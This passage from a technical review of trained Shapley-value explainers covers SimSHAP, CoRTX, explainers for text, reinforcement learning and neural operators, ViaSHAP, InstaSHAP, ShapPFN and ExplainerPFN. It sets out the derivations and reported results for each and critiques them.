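To derive SimSHAP's label, take the Shapley formula and collect the terms for each subset. A subset $S$ that contains feature $i$ appears once, as the prediction after $i$ arrives, with weight $1/\bigl(\binom{d}{|S|}|S|\bigr)$. A subset without feature $i$ also appears once, as the prediction before $i$ arrives, with weight $-1/\bigl(\binom{d}{|S|}(d-|S|)\bigr)$. The full and empty subsets together contribute $(v(D)-v(\emptyset))/d$. All the other weights share the factor

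$$q(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

which is proportional to the Shapley kernel. If $\gamma$ is the sum of $q(S)$ over all subsets except the empty and full ones, then drawing $S$ from the kernel gives the unbiased label

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{v(D)-v(\emptyset)}{d} + \gamma\,v(S)\times\begin{cases} d-|S| & \text{if } i\in S,\\ -|S| & \text{if } i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

(Zhang and colleagues also define a $\gamma$ that is $d-1$ times larger for the least-squares loss. Using it here would give labels of the wrong size.) The second term sums to zero over the features, so every label satisfies efficiency. In the three-feature game, $\gamma=1$ and the six subsets are equally likely:

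| Visible features | $v(S)$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (1.2, −0.3, −0.3) |
| 2 | 0.3 | (−0.1, 0.8, −0.1) |
| 3 | 0.2 | (0, 0, 0.6) |
| 1, 2 | 0.8 | (1.0, 1.0, −1.4) |
| 1, 3 | 0.5 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.7) |
| 2, 3 | 0.3 | (−0.4, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Average | | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |

The average is exact, but the variance is 1.28, or 64 times that of a label from one random ordering. This is partly because an ordering uses two partial subsets instead of one, but mainly because SimSHAP's label multiplies the whole prediction, whereas permutation sampling uses only changes in the prediction. Paired sampling greatly reduces the variance, because the average of the labels from a subset and its complement depends only on the difference between their predictions. In this game, two independent subsets give a variance of 0.64, and a complementary pair gives 0.14. Zhang and colleagues use pairs in all their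 experiments.

The tabular explainers were trained with 64 subsets per input and 1,000 passes through the data. Their errors were comparable to FastSHAP's on census data, bankruptcy data and a 60-feature data set of news articles. Training was faster than FastSHAP's on all three, taking 7.5 minutes instead of 11.1 on the census data. The trained network also ran slightly faster because it skipped efficiency normalization, but skipping that step is a poor choice when accuracy matters.

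On CIFAR-10, with 256 regions per image and only 8 subsets per input, SimSHAP took 324 minutes to train, compared with 98 for FastSHAP. Zhang and colleagues scored the explanations by adding or deleting the highest-ranked regions first. SimSHAP and FastSHAP scored nearly the same when adding regions (0.757 and 0.748, higher is better), but SimSHAP did better when deleting them (−0.302 compared with −0.133, lower is better). These tests don't measure the distance from the true Shapley values, so they don't show whether SimSHAP's noisier labels reduced its accuracy.

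Zhang and colleagues also trained on the Iris data, a small table of flower measurements. The mean distance from the reference values fell from 0.577 with 5 training flowers to 0.144 with 20 and 0.033 with all 120. They warn that a network trained on too few inputs may learn the noise, but their algorithm draws new subsets at every step, so the network has no fixed noise to memorize. The large error with 5 flowers could equally reflect ordinary failure to generalize from so few examples.

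### Few labels of high quality: CoRTX

*CoRTX* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and trains on a small number of nearly exact labels. To need fewer labels, it first trains most of the network without them, using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give related inputs similar internal representations and unrelated inputs different ones.

For each training input, CoRTX makes 30 to 300 copies with about half the features masked at random. It keeps the copy whose prediction is closest to the original's and trains an encoder to give the two similar representations, distinct from those of the other inputs in the batch. A small three-layer network then learns to turn these representations into attributions, using labels for only some of the training inputs.

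Inputs with similar predictions don't always have similar attributions, although the pairing assumes they do. In an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, a model computes the OR of two features that both equal 1, with zero as the baseline. Masking the second feature leaves the prediction at 1 but changes the attributions from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). Chuang and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the attributions, but it includes a term that stays positive even when the predictions are equal. The evidence for the pairing is therefore experimental. On census data, choosing the closest copy worked better than choosing a random copy or the most different one.

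Chuang and colleagues labeled the census data with exact Shapley values, the bankruptcy data with estimates from 200,000 permutations per input, and CIFAR-10 with KernelSHAP estimates from 2,048 samples. On both tabular data sets, CoRTX outperformed a network trained on the same labels without the contrastive stage. Both methods outperformed FastSHAP once they had labels for more than 5% of the training inputs. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the labels, CoRTX and FastSHAP each did better on two of the four tests that mask or reveal the highest-ranked regions.

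Chuang and colleagues conclude that high-quality labels can greatly help an explainer even when only 5% of the inputs have them. But on the bankruptcy data, giving 5% of the inputs 200,000 permutations each takes as much sampling as giving every input 10,000. The paper does not include the natural comparison, a network trained on those 10,000-permutation labels. The contrastive stage adds further computation. As the algorithm is written, each pass through the bankruptcy data runs the target model on 300 masked copies of every input, whereas Covert and colleagues' noisiest ImageNette labels took only 512 evaluations per image in total.

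The CIFAR-10 labels were also less precise than you would expect from the argument for high-quality labels. In their ImageNette experiments, Covert and colleagues treat KernelSHAP labels of similar precision as noisy, and they used a million samples to compute reference values.

### Many noisy labels or a few good ones

Suppose $K$ model evaluations are available for labelling and each label uses $m$ of them, so $K/m$ inputs can be labelled. Averaging more samples divides the label variance by $m$, but it also divides the number of training steps with new inputs by $m$. In the theorem for linear models, these effects cancel in the part of the bound that comes from noise. The other part, which exists even with exact labels, grows in proportion to $m$. The best choice is therefore to label as many inputs as possible, using the fewest evaluations that give an unbiased label. Some explainers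 for reinforcement learning do this with a single sample per target.

Covert and colleagues found similar results in data valuation, where every sample requires retraining a model. For CIFAR-10 images, labels made from only 5 samples had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, while the network's predictions reached 0.81. On two tabular data sets with 50 samples per label, the network's predictions were only slightly more accurate than its labels when there were 250 examples, but much more accurate when there were 10,000. The gap grew partly because the labels became less accurate as the data sets grew.

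None of this settles the question for neural networks, and Covert and colleagues leave the direct comparison to future work. The theorem counts only label evaluations, but every additional input also has to pass through the explainer during training. When each label takes only a few evaluations, training the explainer can take more computation than producing the labels. Covert and colleagues also acknowledge that very noisy labels can make training unstable.

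The number of available inputs matters too. A company with millions of unlabelled customer records is unlikely to run out, but a hospital with a few hundred scans might. Once every input has a label, the remaining computation is better used to improve those labels, or to draw new ones during training as SimSHAP does.

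## Explainers for text, reinforcement learning and physical simulations

The explainers described so far take inputs with a fixed list of features and explain a model that no longer changes. But texts vary in length, and a reinforcement-learning agent and the situations it encounters both change as it learns. In physical simulations, the measuring points can move from one input to the next.

### Text classification

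A text classifier's features are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a restaurant review can have hundreds. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much sampled Shapley estimates for such inputs depend on the random seed. (Chapter 6 of Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reprints the paper.) They used 500 examples from Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The target models were fine-tuned versions of BERT. Yang and colleagues explained each example with five seeds and computed the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if two runs put the tokens in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

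| Estimator | Yelp: correlation between runs | Yelp: shared tokens in the top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: correlation between runs | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 89 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 | 0.75 | 128 |

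With 200 subsets, a common choice, two runs on the same review agreed on about one of their top five tokens. Longer texts gave less stable rankings, which is unsurprising because a review with more than 200 tokens has more unknown attributions than 200 subsets can determine. Squared error can be low even when rankings are unstable. With 25 subsets on Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to zero, but the rank correlation was only 0.04.

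Yang and colleagues therefore used 25 orderings for each training label. They computed labels for 25,000 reviews, took 9,815 for MNLI from a public collection, and trained on 80% of each set. Given the argument for noisy labels in the previous section, they might have done better to spread the same computation over 25 times as many reviews, with one ordering each.

The explainer is a pretrained BERT that turns each token into a vector, followed by one linear layer that turns each vector into an attribution. The same layer applies to every token, so the explainer can handle texts of different lengths. Training minimizes the squared error against the stored labels, which avoids the memory problem that made FastSHAP unstable on text. Yang and colleagues hid tokens by replacing them with BERT's padding token and ran the original classifier on the result, without training a surrogate on masked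 texts. The labels may therefore include some missingness bias, which the explainer would learn too.

The next table gives each method's rank correlation with estimates from 25 orderings.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 2 orderings | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 orderings | 0.60 | 0.47 |
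| 5 orderings | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Explainer network | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Explainer network plus 2 orderings | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Explainer network plus 5 orderings | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Another 25 orderings | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The explainer is about as accurate as an estimate from three sampled orderings on Yelp and two on MNLI. This accuracy is modest, and noise in the reference estimates accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. If the noise in separate runs is independent, exact Shapley values would correlate with the reference at roughly 0.92 on Yelp and 0.87 on MNLI.

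The explainer's speed is more impressive, at less than 50 milliseconds per text. Yang and colleagues describe this as up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 subsets, but KernelSHAP is much less accurate at that setting. Matching the explainer's accuracy takes three orderings of a Yelp review, or about 22 seconds at the measured speed, so at equal accuracy the explainer is more than 400 times faster.

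The paper also reports squared errors, but the Yelp figures can't all be on the same scale. The squared difference between two sets of 25-ordering estimates averages 0.0066. About half of that is noise in the reference, which no network can predict, so the explainer's error should be at least 0.0033, but the paper reports 0.0000045. Rank correlation, which Yang and colleagues treat as the main metric, does not depend on the scale.

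A trained explainer always returns the same attributions for the same text, but retraining it changes them. The rank correlation between explainers trained on the same data with different seeds was 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI, similar to that of sampling with 25 orderings. When each explainer was trained on a random tenth of the data, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.45. Yang and colleagues call the explainer stable even then, which seems generous. A user who sees only one trained network can easily overlook this variation.

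The rows that combine the explainer with sampled orderings show how to improve an explanation when more time is available. The method adds the network's output to the sampled orderings as if it were one more. (As printed, the algorithm divides the sum by one too few, which inflates the attributions without changing their ranking.) With five orderings, the network adds only 0.02 to the correlation. Giving its output more weight would probably help, since it is about as accurate as two or three orderings.

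Yang and colleagues tested only BERT classifiers, but they expect the method to carry over to large language models because it needs only the model's outputs and a few thousand labelled examples. Applying it to a model that generates text would require choosing what $v(S)$ measures, since a generated answer is a sequence of tokens. One option is the log-probability of a fixed answer, in which case the explainer would also need that answer as input. Producing the labels would take far more computation too. With 25 orderings, labelling one 1,000-token prompt takes about 25,000 runs of the language model, and labelling 5,000 such prompts takes about 125 million. Treating whole sentences as features would greatly reduce this number.

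### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action according to its policy and receives a reward. It learns to maximize its return, the sum of its future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt FastSHAP to such agents with a method called FastSVERL. For any state, it can explain:

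- behaviour: the probability that the agent takes a particular action
- prediction: the return that the agent expects to receive from that state
- outcome: the return that the agent actually receives on average

An agent's behaviour and the outcome it achieves can have very different explanations. Suppose a traffic light determines which of two equally fast routes a delivery robot takes. The light has a large effect on the robot's behaviour but none on the outcome.

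For behaviour and prediction, Beechey and Şimşek use conditional removal and weight each state by how often the agent visits it. They estimate $v(S)$ with a surrogate model, which they call a characteristic model.

Outcomes are harder to explain, because $v(S)$ is the return the agent would receive if it saw only the features in $S$ when in the state being explained and acted normally in every other state. Each pair of a state and a subset defines a different policy, whose return has to be learned. Even a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 53 states and 8 features, has 13,568 such pairs. Beechey and Şimşek train one network to estimate all these returns, with the state being explained and the subset as extra inputs.

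The explainer then trains on FastSHAP's loss. Beechey and Şimşek apply efficiency normalization only after training, which still gives exact Shapley values at the optimum. But normalizing during training as well made FastSHAP more accurate, so it would probably help FastSVERL too.

Agents usually store their experience while they learn, and reusing it avoids collecting more. But much of it comes from earlier, worse policies that visited different states, so averaging over it gives the wrong $v(S)$ for the current policy. The exact correction would weight each stored state by how often the current policy visits it relative to the old policy, but these frequencies are unknown. Beechey and Şimşek instead weight each state by the probability that the current policy takes the stored action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it.

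This substitute does not correct the state frequencies. The loss for a state does not depend on which action the agent took there, so only the average weight matters. If the old policy could have taken every action that the current one might, that average is

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 1 .$$

Every state therefore keeps its old weight on average, and the correction only adds noise. This fits the results in a small grid world, where the raw weights gave larger errors than no weights. Dividing the weights by their sum in each batch did reduce the error, there and in Mastermind. This may help because it limits the influence of rare, very large weights, so states from policies unlike the current one count for less. In Mastermind, the error was still higher than that of a surrogate trained on new data from the current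 policy.

An explainer trained for one version of the agent becomes outdated as the agent learns. Beechey and Şimşek trained the agent, the surrogate and the explainer together on a small Mastermind game. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low throughout. Explaining an agent while it learns may therefore take more updates than training the agent itself.

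**Single-sample targets.** Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to train the explainer without a surrogate for behaviour and prediction. Whenever the loss calls for $v(S)$, they draw one random state that matches the visible features and use the agent's output there. In the earlier credit example, where $v$ is 0.9 with only home ownership visible, a single-sample target would be 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. If the explainer's attributions imply a value of $q$ for this subset, the expected squared error is $(0.9-q)^2 + 0.09$. The 0.09 is the variance of the target and, as with noisy labels, does not change the best attributions. (The printed proof leaves out this variance term, which does not affect its conclusion.)

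On the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and matched the accuracy of training on exact values of $v(S)$. It saved little time for outcome explanations, because most of their computation goes into learning the returns.

Beechey and Şimşek expect the idea to extend to supervised learning, but doing so requires examples that match the visible features exactly, which are rare when features are continuous. Single-sample targets would be much easier to use with marginal removal, because any example can supply the hidden values.

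On the small game, the surrogates and the explainer all reached a mean squared error below 0.01. That threshold is fairly loose, because it allows a typical error of 0.1 per feature when the explainer divides an action's probability among eight features. Errors for behaviour and prediction were also low on the largest Mastermind game with exact values for comparison, which had 15 features and more than 100,000 states.

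Beechey and Şimşek also trained on games with 24 to 36 features and up to $2.8\times10^{11}$ states. Training took a similar number of updates at every size, but these runs show only that the loss levelled off. The explainer for behaviour had a final loss between 0.001 and 0.002. This looks small partly because the loss averages over 81 possible actions, most of which usually have a probability near zero. Even an explainer that attributed zero to every feature would have a loss of at most about 0.025.

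### Physical simulations

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as the temperature along a rod now to the temperature half a second later. Engineers use neural operators as fast substitutes for numerical simulations. The same trained network accepts a function measured at 128 points or at 1,024, and the points need not be evenly spaced.

A fixed list of features doesn't work for such a model. If the grid spacing along the rod is halved, there are twice as many features, and each receives roughly half as much credit. On irregular grids, the same position in the list can also refer to different places, so an explainer with one output per list position would have nothing consistent to learn. In one data set of air flowing past a cylinder, for example, the cylinder's position varies and the grid changes with it.

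*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) trains the explainer to return a density over space. Integrating the density over a region gives that region's attribution, much as integrating population density over a district gives its population. The density does not depend on how the space is divided.

**The Aumann–Shapley value.** The theory comes from Aumann and Shapley's work on games with infinitely many players. Imagine dividing the input into a huge number of tiny cells and adding them in random order. When a fraction $t$ of the cells has arrived, about a fraction $t$ of every region is present. If the model responds smoothly to regional averages, this patchwork has nearly the same effect as the whole input at strength $t$. A region's attribution is therefore the effect of strengthening that region slightly, averaged over all values of $t$. Let $F$ be the model's output at one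 chosen location, $\bar u$ the baseline input, $h$ the difference between the actual input and the baseline, and $\mathbf 1_B$ a mask that equals 1 inside region $B$ and 0 outside. Then

$$\phi(B)=\int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,F\bigl(\bar u+t\,h+\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1_B h\bigr)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}\,dt .$$

Suppose a model multiplies the average temperatures of a rod's left and right halves. Both averages are 1, and the baseline is 0. At strength $t$, both halves are at temperature $t$, so warming the left half increases the output at a rate of $t$. The average of $t$ from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so each half receives 0.5. The two halves share their interaction equally, as they would with ordinary Shapley values.

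Integrated gradients, an established method for explaining neural networks, uses the same formula and needs no training, but it requires the model's gradients. When the output is a yes-or-no decision, it returns zero everywhere, because a small change in the input almost never changes the decision. OperatorSHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it can explain such decisions.

Stiller and colleagues prove that the density exists for Fourier neural operators, a common type, when the activation functions and masks are smooth. Ordinary Shapley values approach this density as the grid becomes finer, which justifies training on ordinary grids. Strictly, the convergence theorem covers one fixed set of masks, but training uses a different set for each resolution.

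**The training loop.** OperatorSHAP keeps FastSHAP's loss and the Shapley kernel but makes four changes:

- Each input comes with its own grid, whose cells are the features, and with a randomly drawn location $x^*$ whose output the explainer has to explain. An extra input channel marks $x^*$ with a small bump, so one explainer can serve every location.
- The explainer returns a density, and integrating it over each cell gives one attribution per cell.
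- Efficiency normalization shares the missing amount among the cells in proportion to their area.
- The target model's output at $x^*$ supplies $v(S)$, with the hidden cells set to the baseline, so OperatorSHAP needs no surrogate.

The explainer is itself a neural operator, usually with nearly the same architecture as the target model, so it accepts any grid the target model does. For the irregular grids, Stiller and colleagues group the points into 64 boxes to limit the number of features.

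The choice of baseline strongly affects Shapley values. A baseline of zero makes sense for temperature measured relative to the surroundings, but in a model of water seeping through rock, zero permeability makes each hidden cell a barrier. When Stiller and colleagues used the average permeability instead, sampled Shapley values on a 1,024-cell grid had a median correlation of −0.24 with those for the zero baseline. Both sets of values can be correct, because they measure each cell's effect relative to different baselines.

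For some equations, such as the heat equation, the density has a simple formula, so Stiller and colleagues could check the explainer without sampling. In the heat equation, the later temperature at $x^*$ is a weighted sum of the initial temperatures, with weights that form a bell curve around $x^*$. With a baseline of zero, the exact density at each point is the weight times the initial temperature there. In this test, the bell curve had a standard deviation of a tenth of the rod's length, and the explainer for the Fourier neural operator closely matched the exact density.

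The advection equation moves a pattern along at constant speed without changing its shape. The later value at $x^*$ therefore depends only on the initial value at a single point upstream, here 30% of the domain away, which should receive all the credit. Stiller and colleagues tested explainers for two target models, a Fourier neural operator and one based on wavelets, and both explainers gave credit to the correct point. But the Fourier model's explainer had a larger spike at $x^*$ itself, where the initial value should have no effect.

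Stiller and colleagues attribute the spike to the target model. Its layers have skip connections, which pass the value at each point directly towards the output there, so the model's output at $x^*$ can depend on the initial value at $x^*$ even though the equation has no such dependence. The explainer could also have produced the spike, since it has the same kind of skip connections and receives a marker at $x^*$. This is less likely, at least on coarse grids, because the explainer's predictions agreed with sampled Shapley values, with a median correlation of 0.97 on 32 points. A more direct test would be to change the input only at $x^*$ and see whether the model's output there changes.

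Both equations are easy cases because they are linear. The initial values at different points do not interact, so the attributions are the same whatever order the cells are added in. The checks show that the explainer can learn to assign credit to the right locations, but they do not test how well it divides credit among cells that interact.

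## Networks that predict and explain together, or explain without querying the model

Most of the explainers described so far learn from an already trained target model. Some newer designs use one network to produce both the prediction and its attributions. Another explains a separate target model without running it.

### ViaSHAP: a prediction that is the sum of its attributions

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a classifier that returns one number per feature for each class and adds them up to get the score for that class. These numbers explain ViaSHAP's own predictions, so anyone who wants such explanations for an existing model has to replace that model.

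Numbers that add up to a prediction are not necessarily Shapley values, so the training loss combines the usual prediction loss with FastSHAP's squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{x}\Bigl(\ell\bigl(y,F(x)\bigr)+\beta\sum_j \mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(F_j(x_S)-F_j(\mathbf 0)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_{ij}(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]\Bigr),\qquad F_j(x)=\sum_i\phi_{ij}(x).$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $j$ runs over the classes and $\beta$ sets the weight of the Shapley loss. The masked input $x_S$ has its hidden features set to their averages, which are zero after standardization, and $\mathbf 0$ is the fully masked input. The network's own predictions serve as the value function. Suppose it returns the attributions (0.3, 0.1) for a complete input with two features, and so predicts their sum, 0.4. With only the first feature visible, it predicts 0.37. If $F(\mathbf 0)=0$, the first feature alone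 should have received 0.37 instead of 0.3, and the squared error is 0.0049.

FastSHAP keeps the surrogate fixed, so training can reduce the Shapley loss only by changing the attributions. ViaSHAP can also reduce it by changing the network's predictions. Since no attributions can fit an interaction exactly, the loss favors a network with weaker interactions.

Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network with the lowest possible Shapley loss returns exact Shapley values, but their proof assumes that this loss is zero. That would require each $\phi_i(x)$ to equal the prediction with only feature $i$ visible, which rules out interactions between features. The result can be proved without that assumption. Moving credit between features leaves every prediction unchanged, so a sufficiently flexible network will divide the credit in whatever way minimizes the Shapley loss. As with FastSHAP, that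 division is the Shapley values, provided that $F(\mathbf 0)=0$. Otherwise each attribution is too large by $F(\mathbf 0)/d$.

Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 tabular data sets against XGBoost (a boosted-tree method), random forests and TabNet, all with default settings. They measured AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The best version of ViaSHAP used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, whose connections are learned curves instead of single weights. This version had the best average rank and beat XGBoost on just over half of the data sets, though its lead over the tree methods was not statistically significant. Versions built from ordinary fully connected layers did significantly worse.

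They also report that the Shapley loss makes the network a better classifier. Adding the loss to the same network raised AUC on 15 data sets and lowered it on 6. Most of the changes were below 0.01. By far the largest, from 0.458 to 0.827, was on a data set where the network trained without the loss had done worse than guessing. The loss may act as a regularizer that prevents some failures of untuned training.

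The reference values for measuring attribution accuracy came from running KernelSHAP on the ViaSHAP model until it converged. A FastSHAP explainer was also trained for the same model. The table shows seven of the data sets. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference values, and a negative $R^2$ means the attributions are less accurate than giving every feature the average attribution.

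| Data set | Features | XGBoost AUC | ViaSHAP AUC | ViaSHAP $R^2$ | FastSHAP $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.993 | 0.914 |
| Adult (census) | 14 | 0.928 | 0.919 | 0.952 | 0.853 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Satellite | 36 | 0.992 | 0.944 | 0.873 | 0.126 |
| Theorem proving | 51 | 0.858 | 0.810 | 0.429 | 0.367 |
| Jannis | 54 | 0.871 | 0.861 | 0.722 | 0.776 |
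| Indian Pines | 220 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.333 | −0.615 |

Across all 25 data sets, the median $R^2$ was 0.93 for ViaSHAP and 0.89 for FastSHAP, and ViaSHAP scored higher on 21 of them. FastSHAP's worst averages come partly from a few inputs with very large errors. The target model was also trained to suit ViaSHAP's attributions, so the comparison doesn't show that FastSHAP would do worse on an ordinary classifier.

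These attributions come from a version of ViaSHAP without a link function, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. This version did not have the best average rank. Removing the link function made the attributions much more accurate, but it also lowered the AUC on Satellite from 0.996 to 0.944.

A larger $\beta$ also made the attributions more accurate, with little effect on AUC until $\beta$ exceeded about 200 and training broke down. Part of this gain may come from the network learning weaker interactions, which would make its predictions easier to explain, but Alkhatib and colleagues didn't measure interaction strength.

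ViaSHAP explained 1,000 Adult predictions in about 3 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for KernelSHAP. On Indian Pines, KernelSHAP took 12 hours. ViaSHAP's extra computation happens during training, which took about four times as long on Adult with 32 subsets per input.

These results all used baseline removal. With marginal removal, AUC fell on 13 of the 14 data sets, and $R^2$ was negative on 11. Alkhatib and colleagues don't explain the failure, but part of the cause may be that ViaSHAP's attributions sum to $F(x)$, whereas marginal Shapley values sum to $F(x)$ minus the average prediction. Unless that average is near zero, every attribution is off by the same amount, which lowers $R^2$ but doesn't change the ranking. The Phonemes results fit this pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.85 and an $R^2$ of −8.2. On another data set even the rank correlation was about zero, so something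 else must also have gone wrong.

### What additive models reveal about Shapley values

A network with zero Shapley loss would be a generalized additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up one curve per feature: $F(x)=f_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$. GAMs are easy to interpret because one can plot every curve. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) works out how GAMs relate to Shapley values under conditional removal.

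Their analysis splits the value function into a separate effect for every subset of features:

$$m_S(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),\qquad \phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

For a single feature, $m_S$ is the change in the prediction when that feature is added first. For a pair, it is the joint effect of the two features beyond their separate effects. The second formula divides each effect equally among its features.

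In the three-feature game from the first section, features 1 and 2 have an interaction of +0.2, which Enouen and Liu would call synergy. The earlier credit model shows the opposite, redundancy. For an applicant with a high income and a home, income alone raises the expected prediction by 0.5 and home ownership alone raises it by 0.4. Together they raise it by only 0.5 because they carry much of the same information, so their interaction is −0.4. Splitting this interaction equally between the two features gives conditional Shapley values of 0.3 for income and 0.2 for home ownership.

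If $v$ has no interactions, the Shapley value of each feature depends on that feature alone, so an explainer needs only $d$ one-dimensional curves to be exact. If interactions involve at most $k$ features, sums of functions of up to $k$ features are enough. With larger interactions, an additive explainer of order $k$ can no longer represent every Shapley value. A general network, such as a FastSHAP explainer, still can, although interactions may make the values harder to learn.

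Interactions limit what we can learn from even exact Shapley values. The values 0.3 and 0.2 could also come from a model in which income adds 0.3, home ownership adds 0.2 and the two do not interact. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of the models has interactions.

They use the connection to train an additive explainer, InstaSHAP, with the loss

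$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le k}\phi_T(x_T)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $S$ comes from the Shapley kernel and the outputs are centred so that $v_x(\emptyset)=0$. FastSHAP's attribution for a feature can depend on the entire input, but each term $\phi_T$ here receives only the features in $T$. Dividing each term equally among its features gives the Shapley values. The additive model can replace the target model, in which case it explains its own predictions. It can also imitate an existing model, but then its attributions describe that model only as well as the imitation fits.

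On synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP had a lower squared error than FastSHAP throughout training. Enouen and Liu built that data from low-order interactions, which suits an additive explainer. Their tests on real data compare the accuracy of additive models with that of ordinary networks:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary network | One feature per term | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
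| Hourly bike rentals | unexplained variance (lower is better) | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Tree cover type | accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird families, 37 classes | accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

For bike rentals, the main interaction is between the hour and whether it is a working day, since commuters travel at different times from weekend riders. For tree cover, altitude and soil type are partly redundant. Low-order interactions closed the gap on both tabular datasets. On the bird images, the additive model remained far behind even with terms that each covered a 3 × 3 block of image patches.

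Enouen and Liu suggest using this gap as a test. If a GAM matches the target model's accuracy, one can generally trust its Shapley values, and if not, one should be wary. The warning is sound, since a large gap shows that interactions matter unless the GAM was badly trained. But a match is not enough when features are correlated. The credit model uses only income, so a GAM can reproduce it perfectly, yet the conditional values still contain a hidden interaction of −0.4. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's own theorems, which show that some GAMs have interactions under conditional removal.

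They also write that using SHAP on the bird classifier loses at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. That loss applies to the additive model. The Shapley values still sum to the classifier's full prediction, but a user can't tell from them which patches matter only in combination.

### Shapley regression inside a pretrained table model

ViaSHAP must be retrained for every data set. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) avoids this with ShapPFN, a small pretrained model of the same kind as TabPFN, with ViaSHAP's loss built in. ShapPFN returns a base value for the table and one attribution per feature for each row. Its prediction for a row is the sum of the base value and that row's attributions, so ShapPFN, like ViaSHAP, explains only its own predictions.

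ShapPFN uses marginal removal, which had failed in ViaSHAP. During training, it fills hidden features with values from a few randomly chosen rows and averages the resulting predictions. Its separate base value may be one reason this works, since the attributions no longer have to account for the average prediction.

Sena and Azevedo trained the model on 256,000 synthetic binary-classification tables, each with two to five features and at most 200 rows. On 45 real data sets from the OpenML-CC18 benchmark, its average AUC was 0.848, the same as that of the base architecture without the Shapley additions. Random forests averaged 0.851 and the full TabPFN v2 averaged 0.872. The comparison seems to have used small training tables, because a random forest reached only 0.843 on the electricity data, compared with 0.970 in Alkhatib and colleagues' tests with 36,000 training rows. The model may therefore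 not match random forests on large tables.

Sena and Azevedo compared the attributions with KernelSHAP's on 50 rows from each of 14 data sets with few features. The average $R^2$ was 0.963 and the average rank correlation was 0.954. Without the Shapley loss, the same additive architecture had an $R^2$ of only 0.179, so forcing attributions to sum to the prediction is not enough to make them Shapley values.

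ShapPFN averaged 0.06 seconds per data set, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Two slow data sets dominate KernelSHAP's average, and the typical speedup (a geometric mean) was 1,364-fold. KernelSHAP is particularly slow here because every model evaluation must process the labelled table as well as the masked row.

The largest of the 14 tables had ten features, twice as many as any training table, and the lowest $R^2$, 0.919. ShapPFN also makes predictions for benchmark tables with more than 70 features, but Sena and Azevedo did not check its attributions on them because KernelSHAP would have taken too long.

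### ExplainerPFN: attributions without access to the model

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates a model's Shapley values from a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. It is meant for people who have this data but cannot run the model, who might include a rejected loan applicant or an outside auditor.

It learns to do this from hundreds of thousands of synthetic tasks:

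1. Draw a random causal graph with two to ten variables and generate a table from it.
2. Choose some variables as features and one as a yes-or-no target, and train a small neural network to predict the target.
3. Compute that network's Shapley values, exactly for a small number of features and by permutation sampling otherwise.
4. Train ExplainerPFN, a transformer based on TabPFN, to predict the Shapley values from the features and the network's predictions.

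ExplainerPFN then explains new tables without further training. Three corrections adjust the average and spread of its outputs and make each row's attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

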